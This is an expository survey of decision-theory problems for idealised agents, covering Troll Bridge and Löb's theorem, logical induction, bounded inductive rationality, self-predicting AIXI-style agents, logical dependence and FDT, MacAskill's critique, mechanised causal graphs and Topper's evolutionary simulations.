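Demski's *Troll Bridge* credits Sam Eisenstat with a problem in which the chicken rule works against the agent that uses it. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the first version, crossing is worth 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it is inconsistent, while staying put is worth 0.

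The agent takes the action with the highest payoff that it can prove. This has the chicken rule built in. If PA proved that the agent will not cross, it would also prove "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", because the "if" clause would be false, and the agent would cross. The agent's reasoning goes wrong as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
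2. It crosses only if PA has also proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for something the agent actually does, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.
6. PA also proves that staying put yields 0, so the agent doesn't cross.

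The decision is defensible. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so this agent could never prove that the bridge is safe. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. The agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

The problem is worse when the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose the agent maximises expected utility, is certain of whatever PA proves, and crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that zero probability. An agent that thought this had a 1% chance of happening ought to value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But a similar argument from Löb's theorem convinces it that crossing yields exactly −10, however unlikely it thinks an explosion is. It would stay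 put even if the explosion had a utility of −0.000001 instead of −10, although an agent that weighed the risk would cross.

One reader thought the reasoning sounded sane in plain words: an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it must have proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the agent should stay put. Demski accepted the paraphrase but doubted that it was sound advice. A chess player considering a move shouldn't assume that she must be insane to play it and will therefore play the rest of the game badly. She can't tell whether the move is insane until she has worked out its consequences without that assumption. Otherwise, she might avoid a good move only because it looks insane, when it might look insane only because she avoids it.

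Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In both problems the agent avoids an act because it would indicate an internal fault. Proof-based agents, like followers of EDT, add the act to what they know and see what follows. The chicken rule protects them from the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem but exposes them to the troll, so Demski sees a catch-22. Giving up the rule would bring back the spurious proofs, which are much more common than problems like Troll Bridge.

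### Crossing anyway

An agent that intervenes on its output can cross. Fiona would set her output to "cross" and recompute only what depends on it. The consistency of PA doesn't depend on it, so if she was confident that PA was consistent, she would expect to cross safely. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski agrees that any theory with its own notion of "what would happen if" can escape the troll. An agent using such a theory can know a proof that crossing implies disaster and still expect crossing to go well. The argument from Löb's theorem then fails, because a proof that crossing is bad wouldn't keep the agent from crossing for a sensible reason.

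But Demski also thinks such freedom is costly. He claims that if an agent's expectation of what would happen if it acted differs from its expectation given that it acts, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose. This is an argument for EDT, whose followers refuse to cross.

He proposes that the two expectations should agree in every real situation but may differ in hypothetical ones. Suppose both value crossing at 10. The argument from Löb's theorem begins by supposing that PA proves crossing is worth −10. Under that supposition, the agent's expectation *given* that it crosses falls to −10, but its expectation of what would happen *if* it crossed can remain at 10. It would then still cross, and the bridge would hold, so the argument fails to prove that crossing is worth −10. Without that proof, both expectations stay at 10, and the bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

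This avoids the catch-22 elegantly, but Demski had no worked-out theory for aligning the two expectations without forcing them to be equal. He also considered an agent that takes logical proofs a little less seriously. Such an agent might cross the bridge, but he found the idea unprincipled because an agent that reasoned more carefully would make worse decisions.

### Learning from what happens

An agent might instead learn the consequences of its acts from experience. One promising tool was logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and colleagues devised for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which simple programs trade bets on the statements. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant describes how this market can mislead an agent. A trader bets that a good act would turn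 out badly, and the agent believes the market and avoids the act. Because the agent never performs the act, the bet is never settled, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round. Garrabrant regards this as the same problem as the spurious proof.

An agent could act at random now and then to get some evidence about every option, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that a random act may have different consequences from the same act done regularly. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a tiny chance of a random theft, so the agent could get the job and profit from such a theft. If the agent learned from this to steal regularly, the interviewer would see that in its code and wouldn't hire it.

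Random trials don't defeat the troll either, because it can blow up the bridge during them. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent using logical induction might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then discover the argument from Löb's theorem and never cross again.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, take a different approach. Their agent faces a long series of decisions, receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each, and never has to say what an option it didn't take would have paid. In each round it makes a choice and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends a choice and promises a reward. The agent is boundedly rational if it meets two conditions:

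- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It must try the hypothesis's recommendations again and again, and the total shortfall of the rewards below the promises must grow without limit.

Suppose such an agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, with $10 counting as a reward of 1 and $5 as 0.5. If it always takes the $5 and estimates its reward at 0.5, the hypothesis that taking the $10 yields 1 predicts a higher reward in every round. The agent has to test that hypothesis, whatever it has proved about its own behaviour. Every test yields the predicted reward, so the agent never gets grounds for rejecting the hypothesis. It must eventually raise its estimate to 1, and to avoid overestimating,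 it must take the $10 in nearly every round.

The theory also handles a problem that an agent who knows all logical truths cannot solve. The safe option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent who knew it would choose the safe option would know that the other was worth 1, and would switch. But if it knew it would switch, it would know that the other was worth 0, and would switch back. A boundedly rational agent covers the hypothesis "take the safe option and get 0.5", which is always accurate when followed. If the agent took the other option one time in ten, it would average only 0.45, while its estimate would have to be at least 0.5. So it learns to take the safe option almost always.

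Oesterheld and colleagues prove that computable agents of this kind exist. In their construction, hypotheses bid in an auction each round for the right to make the choice. The winner pays its bid and keeps the reward, so a hypothesis that bids too much runs out of money.

In Newcomb's problem, these agents learn to take one box because the hypothesis that recommends it correctly predicts a large reward. When two of them play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, they can learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about the current round. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee it. It guarantees each player only the highest reward that player could secure whatever the other did.

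These guarantees hold in the limit, so an agent may choose badly for any finite length of time, and the theory provides no guidance for a choice that comes only once. The agent also cannot be one of its own hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from some trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a certain time must itself run for longer than that.

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an agent relying on its later self. To trust whatever that self will prove, the agent would have to accept that anything provable is true, but by Löb's theorem it can prove this only for statements it can already prove. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and two co-authors credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that agents who reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle. They also sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve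 their decision procedure. Reasoning with probabilities thus helps an agent trust its successors, but it doesn't lead the agent to cross the bridge.

### Predicting oneself as part of the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do include themselves in their hypotheses. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. AIXI gives every computable environment some prior weight, with more for simpler ones, and plans the actions it expects to earn the most reward. But it treats its own choices as coming from outside the environment. The paper's agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, so they predict their own actions along with everything else.

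If an agent is uncertain which universe it is in, its own acts are evidence about which one it is. Suppose such an agent is about to play the twin prisoner's dilemma and considers four universes, each with the other player's choice fixed. It gives weight 3/8 to the universe where both cooperate, 3/8 to the one where both defect, and 1/8 to each of the two where only one player cooperates.

| | Chance that the other cooperates if the agent cooperates | Chance that the other cooperates if the agent defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
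|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent updates on its own act | 75% | 25% | $750,000 | $251,000 |
| Agent updates only on what it observes | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Meulemans and colleagues adopt the rule in the first row, a form of EDT. In a footnote, they set FDT aside as hard to formalise in their setting. They also argue that ideal learners would expect other agents to resemble them. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a prior that favours simplicity gives the former more weight.

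Their main results assume a "grain of truth", meaning the agent gives the actual universe a nonzero prior probability. Its predictions then converge on the truth, even if other agents in that universe keep learning and changing. When several such agents interact, each plays nearly a best response to its own beliefs.

The assumption is hard to satisfy. Suppose Ann's hypotheses cover only some of the policies Bob might follow, and Bob's cover only some of those Ann might follow. Ann's best policy may not be among Bob's hypotheses. If Bob adds it, his best policy may change to one Ann hasn't considered. If she adds that policy, her own best policy may change again. AIXI has this problem in an extreme form. It considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so it has no hypothesis about a world that contains another AIXI.

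One solution is a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about the probable outputs of programs that can consult the same oracle. It avoids the liar paradox by sometimes answering at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to return 1, then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program returns 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong because the probability is exactly one half. Earlier researchers had shown that such oracles exist and had used them to let AIXI-like agents reason about one another. Meulemans and colleagues extend this to agents that predict themselves, and they prove that an alternative, which they call a reflective universal inductor, also exists. These proofs concern idealised agents that nobody could run as actual programs.

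The choice of hypotheses matters a great deal. Meulemans and colleagues describe a similar agent that Cole Wyeth and Hutter studied in 2025. It also predicts its acts and observations together, but it considers only universes without oracles. Its own behaviour falls outside its hypotheses, and it fails to learn from some sequences of acts and observations.

Even an agent with a grain of truth may remain wrong about acts it never performs, because its predictions converge on what actually happens, which provides no evidence about those acts. Meulemans and colleagues assume a "grain of uncertainty", which gives every possible history a probability above zero. The agent can then calculate what would follow from an unlikely act without dividing by zero. But Demski and Garrabrant had already observed that making such expectations well defined doesn't make them reasonable. An agent that is nearly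 certain to take the $5 can still have a precise but absurd expectation about taking the $10.

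## Which other events depend on the conclusion of one's reasoning

When Fiona sets her output to "one box", she recomputes everything that depends on it. In the problems so far, she has been told that the predictor's forecast depends on her output and that the lesion's effects do not. An agent who isn't told this would have to work out for herself what depends on her output.

The agent is looking for the kind of dependence that holds between two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both add 6288 and 1048 and display 7336. Neither display causes the other, but they agree because both machines compute the same function. This is *logical dependence*. Yudkowsky and Soares use a wider term, *subjunctive dependence*, which also covers ordinary causation. If a scribe copies down whatever the Paris calculator displays, her note subjunctively depends on the display. Coincidences don't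 count as dependence, so if both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

### A variable for the unknown answer

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky begins his argument for putting mathematical results into a causal graph with an example about two envelopes. Someone writes a letter, copies it, and sends one copy to Mars and the other to Venus. A person who hasn't read the letter can learn what is in the Mars envelope by opening the one on Venus. If she read the letter before it was copied, she learns nothing new about one envelope by opening the other.

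This follows from a general rule of causal graphs. If neither of two events causes the other, and someone knows the state of all their common causes but of none of their joint effects, then her uncertainty about one event is independent of her uncertainty about the other.

Suppose two calculators take the place of the envelopes, both set to work out 123 × 456. Before launch she inspects every circuit, so she knows the full physical state of both machines. By the rule, the two displays should then be independent for her. But she hasn't done the multiplication, and she thinks the middle digit of the answer is equally likely to be any of the ten digits. If the displays were independent for her, she would expect their middle digits to match one time in ten. Instead, she is almost certain they will match, and when the calculator on Venus shows 56,088, she expects the same number on Mars.

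A graph that contains only the physical history of the machines therefore breaks the rule. Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a variable for the product, with an arrow to each display. He then applies the same reasoning to the boxes. If an agent has read her own source code and knows that the predictor has a copy, but doesn't yet know what she will decide, her act and the contents of the box are still correlated for her. Neither causes the other, and she has already inspected their physical common causes, so something unobserved must link them. Yudkowsky identifies it as the output of her decision calculation, and invites readers to find another causal graph that fits the same facts.

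The argument assumes that she doesn't know all of mathematics. Anyone who saw at once that the product is 56,088 would have no correlation to explain. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it describes only reasoners who already know such answers. Yudkowsky therefore needs some other theory of uncertainty about arithmetic.

He also assumes that this uncertainty obeys the rules that Pearl and others developed for physical systems. A critic could reject this assumption, keep the physical graph, and record separately that she is slow at multiplication.

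Even if the graph needs the extra variable, letting an agent intervene on it is a further step. An experimenter can test a causal arrow by setting one variable and watching the other, but nobody can make 123 × 456 come out differently. The calculator example is better support for including the variable in the graph than for letting an agent set it.

### Predictors and lesions

The smoking lesion problem shows how much depends on the arrows in the causal graph. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and survival is worth $1,000,000. Gibbard and Harper noticed that renaming the variables in Newcomb's problem turns it into this one. Smoking replaces taking both boxes, the lesion replaces the disposition to take both, and death replaces the empty box.

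Eve, who follows EDT in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, uses only probabilities, so renaming makes no difference to her. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, she values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so she refrains. Carl can also reuse his graph from Newcomb's problem, and he smokes for the same reason that he takes both boxes. Fiona needs a new graph, with no arrow from her output to the cancer, because the lesion doesn't model her reasoning.

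The lesion does affect Fiona's decision, however, by making her like smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give her two possible sets of desires, and so two possible decision functions. Smoking is worth $1,000 to people with the lesion and −$1 to people without it. Fiona can't tell which function she is running. If the chance that she has the lesion is p, setting the first function to "smoke" gains her p × $1,000 and leaves the risk of cancer unchanged, so she smokes.

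This is a poor test of EDT, partly because the agent doesn't know her own desires. (Yudkowsky had excluded such agents from his own theory in 2009.) And if Eve lives among followers of EDT, none of them smoke, so there is no correlation between smoking and the lesion among them.

### Paying for good news

The homeowner with the termite letter knows her own desires, so EDT's defenders can't make the same excuse for her. The predictor's rule for sending the letter produces four cases:

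| | House has termites | House is sound |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay on getting the letter | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse on getting the letter | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

Eve has the letter in her hand, so she compares only the two cells in which it arrives, and she pays.

Fiona compares the two rows. If the chance of termites is 10%, paying costs $100,900 on average and refusing costs $100,000, so she refuses. Carl refuses too, but he imagines the alternative differently.

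Suppose Fiona and Carl each have a house with termites, refuse to pay, and are then asked what would have happened if they had been going to pay. Fiona will say that no letter would have come. Carl will say that the letter would have come anyway, which means that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake.

Knowing herself better doesn't help Eve. Even if she is nearly certain that she will pay, she still concludes that there are termites when she supposes that she refuses. Anyone who can predict her well can therefore charge her for good news that her payment doesn't cause.

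But Fiona also differs from Eve in counting the cases in which no letter comes. If Eve counted them too, that alone could lead her to refuse to pay. Before any letter arrives, neither policy is evidence of termites, so EDT's own method of conditioning would value paying at −$100,900 and refusing at −$100,000. The case is therefore a strong objection to conditioning on an act after reading the letter, but a much weaker objection to conditioning in general.

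### Players who are only similar

Perfect twins are rare, so it matters how much similarity an agent needs before she should cooperate. Suppose the other player's choice matches hers with probability r, whichever choice she makes. With the usual payoffs, her options are worth:

Cooperate: r × $1,000,000

Defect: (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000

Cooperating is better when r exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold that Lewis found for the predictor. The threshold is low because the gain from defecting is small compared with the million at stake. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, uses less lopsided payoffs: 7 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, and 10 for a lone defector and 1 for the player she exploits. Cooperating is then worth 1 + 6r and defecting 10 − 6r, so r must exceed 0.75. In Topper's example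 r is 0.8, which makes cooperating worth 5.8 and defecting 5.2.

The chance of a match need not be the same for both choices. With the million-dollar payoffs, the general result is:

gain from cooperating = (x − y) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

x is the chance that the other player cooperates if the agent's output is "cooperate", and y is the chance that she cooperates if the agent's output is "defect". The agent should cooperate when x exceeds y by more than 0.1 percentage points.

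A record of past agreement doesn't reveal x and y. Suppose two players have made the same choice in about 90% of their games. At least three explanations fit this record:

| Why they agreed | x | y | Better choice for Fiona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently defects 95% of the time | 5% | 5% | Defect, by $1,000 |
| They follow nearly the same reasoning | 90% | 10% | Cooperate, by $799,000 |
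| A shared upbringing inclines both the same way, but neither's reasoning tracks the other's | 50% | 50% | Defect, by $1,000 |

More detailed records would reveal the independent defectors, because their choices are uncorrelated. But records alone can't distinguish between the other two explanations, since the choices may be equally correlated in both. Eve would cooperate in either case if she still found her own choice informative about the other player's, whereas Fiona has to know why the correlation exists.

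*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares how the three kinds of agent could find the probabilities they need. A follower of EDT can observe what similar agents choose in the same problem and how they fare. A follower of CDT can run an experiment in which an outsider assigns acts at random. But nobody can yet say, even in principle, how a follower of FDT could find the probabilities she needs.

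The usual experiment fails because assigning an act at random to one twin leaves the other twin's choice unchanged, so even perfect twins would seem independent. An experimenter could instead rewrite the program that both twins run, which might change both choices. But that would show her what a different program does, and Fiona wants to know what would follow if *this* program returned something else.

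### A graph that somebody has to supply

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this limitation. Their formula takes the graph G as an input, as CDT's does. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody had explained how to infer logical ones, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They would have preferred an operator for supposing any mathematical statement true and updating everything else accordingly, but they didn't know how to define one, so they assumed a graph and used Pearl's interventions.

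This is harder because there is no agreed account of counterpossibles, and so no independent standard for a correct graph. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so either mathematics as a whole is radically different there, or every statement is true, because anything follows from a contradiction. He ends up imagining a world without atoms or electrons, where nothing has any value. If Fiona's unchosen outputs lead to worlds like that, comparing those worlds won't help her decide which boxes to take.

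One of Yudkowsky and Soares's two replies is that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This helps Fiona while she is undecided, but it helps less once she knows her output, because mathematicians who have proved a conjecture usually stop asking what would follow if it were false.

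The other reply is that Fiona's "what ifs" are only tools for calculating. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to notes on scratch paper and say they need not describe possible worlds. She changes one variable in a small graph and recomputes the few variables downstream, which don't include atoms. This answers MacAskill's picture of a worthless world only because somebody left out the arrows from arithmetic to atoms, so the reply relies on the graph it was meant to help justify.

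Some of the theory's supporters hope to do without the graph by conditioning on logical facts. The agent would take "my function returns 'one box'" as a provisional axiom, work out how likely everything else then is, and repeat this for "both boxes". The beliefs that lead her to expect two calculators to agree would also link her output to the forecast. Dai favours an approach of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an evidential version of FDT in a footnote, but set it aside because they had no definition of conditional probability that works when the condition is a false logical sentence. The five-and-ten problem shows the danger, since a program that can prove it won't return a certain output can also prove that returning it would have absurd consequences.

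### Which predictors count

MacAskill also argues that FDT recommends one-boxing far less often than its supporters suppose. If Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, a predictor could go by nationality without modelling anyone's reasoning. Fiona's nationality doesn't depend on her output, so FDT recommends that she take both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing in such cases, but MacAskill replies that the theory then loses much of its original motivation.

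Demski's suggestion is more attractive if the agent knows what the predictor based its prediction on. If she knows that she is Scottish and that the predictor considered nothing else, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice, so even Eve takes both boxes. When the agent doesn't know which of her traits the predictor used, her choice is evidence about that trait, so Eve may take one box while Fiona takes both.

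MacAskill's next case concerns a physical process, S, that inclines people to take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. Like the lesion, S is a mere correlate, so Fiona takes both boxes. In a variant, another agent looks at S and fills the opaque box if S is going to make the chooser take one box. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend one-boxing here, and he finds it arbitrary that sending the same influence through an agent should matter. If S were gradually made more complicated until it was itself a predictor, a tiny physical change would at some point reverse FDT's advice.

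A defender can answer that every theory of this kind has tipping points. The walker's best choice switches when her credence in rain passes one half, and nobody objects to this, because the values of her options change smoothly. The same can hold for Fiona. Suppose she assigns probability w to the hypothesis that S follows her reasoning perfectly, and otherwise treats the money as independent of her output. Taking one box is then better by w × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which rises steadily with w and passes zero at w = 0.001.

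That answer treats w as the probability of some fact, and MacAskill denies that there is such a fact. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign in front of a result whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours shows one. If the sign means the same thing there as it does here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it just adds, as ours does. In MacAskill's view, there are only two physical processes, and which algorithm each one runs depends on how somebody interprets its symbols. He adds that most accounts of computation allow one process to run a great many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match Fiona's decision function, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice of boxes.

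The calculator example is less of a problem for Fiona than MacAskill suggests. Someone who sees 7336 on our calculator can predict −7336 on the foreign one, whether or not the two count as computing the same function. Fiona needs to know how one output varies with the other, not whether they count as the same output. Yudkowsky gave Hanson a similar answer in 2009. A player who reliably does the opposite of what Fiona does depends on her output as much as a twin would.

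The economy is a harder case. With enough freedom to match physical states to steps of a calculation, one can find her function almost anywhere. A defender can reply that a match is useful only if it lets someone predict the economy from the function, without first looking at the economy to construct the match. This requirement rules out many contrived matches, but it doesn't yet give a general account of when two processes compute related functions. MacAskill expects any such account to face the same difficulty.

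### Choosing a rule and treating logic as a cause

MacDermott and colleagues don't solve these problems, but they show which of FDT's recommendations rely on them. They use *mechanised* causal graphs, in which every ordinary variable has a second variable, its mechanism, that determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from this rule to the mechanism behind the prediction. EDT and CDT keep their usual formulas. With RULE for the agent's decision rule and U for utility, FDT becomes:

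FDT: choose the rule f that maximises E(U | do(RULE = f)), in a graph with logical as well as physical causes

FDT therefore departs from CDT in two independent ways. Its followers choose a rule without conditioning on what they have observed, which makes them updateless, and they treat logical consequences as effects. Combining the options yields six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
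|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT that conditions on observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An updateless CDT agent needs no logical arrows to take one box, because the predictor's forecast is a physical effect of her rule. (Carl can object that the predictor examined the rule he had *then*, which he can't affect now.) In the twin problem, both players' rules come from the same source code, but changing the rule on one machine doesn't change it on the other. To conclude that she should cooperate, a causal reasoner has to imagine that the code itself yields a different rule wherever it runs. Of these three problems, only the twin problem requires a theory that works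 by intervention to use a logical graph.

The graphs also help define predictions. Suppose a predictor puts a million in a transparent box if and only if she expects the agent to take only that box. An agent who takes only that box when the million is missing, and not otherwise, makes every forecast wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting forecasts depend on the agent's rule, including what the agent would do on seeing a full box, rather than on the act itself.

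Updateless EDT matches FDT in all three columns. It requires no interventions, and an agent can estimate its probabilities by observation. MacDermott and colleagues think that it differs from FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion, and that it is probably an adequate substitute. It also avoids the cosmic ray problem, since a ray changes the agent's act but not her rule. It still can't assign a value to a rule that she is certain she doesn't follow, and a shared upbringing could still mislead her about a player whose reasoning doesn't track hers. But anyone who doubts that counterpossibles make sense can get most of FDT's advice from updateless EDT.

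### A simulated population

In Topper's main test of FDT, 10,000 simulated agents played the prisoner's dilemma. Each player scored 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the cooperator 1. At the start, a third of the agents followed FDT, a third always cooperated, and a third always defected, as followers of CDT do. Before each game, each player received a signal of the opponent's type, which was right 90% of the time. The agents played 100 games per generation. The program then copied 1% of them, favouring high scorers, removed 1%, favouring low scorers, and gave 0.1% a random new type.

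With these numbers, the FDT agents cooperate when the signal identifies another FDT agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation they average 6.8 points a game, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, and they later take over the population.

When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected because it was too weak for them to risk cooperating, and they spread no faster than CDT agents. They began to win when the signal was right about 65% of the time. They also won when CDT agents started as the large majority, but only because random mutations kept adding new FDT agents. Without mutations, the population stayed at roughly nine CDT agents to one FDT agent.

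Topper ran a similar contest with transparent boxes, random payoffs and predictors of random accuracy. FDT agents quickly dominated in three of the six runs, and the least accurate predictor in those three was right about 69% of the time. In another game, where players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, FDT agents settled at about 78% of the population. Topper concedes that his CDT agents were rather shallow in that game, because he didn't let them model one another.

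The simulations show that agents who cooperate with their own kind can prosper if they recognise one another often enough. Causal theorists already accept that such a disposition can benefit an agent. The simulations don't show how an agent could discover that another player's choice depends on hers, because Topper built that dependence into the program by assuming that two FDT agents who receive the same signal make the same choice. He says the main open problem is how to detect such links from data.

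He also tied each agent's signal to its true type, which excluded impostors. Suppose a defector who gives off the FDT signal 90% of the time enters a population of only FDT agents. Her opponents cooperate in 90% of her games, so she averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points, while the FDT agents average 6.7 against one another. Defectors like her would spread until the FDT agents could no longer use the signal to identify whose choices depended on theirs.
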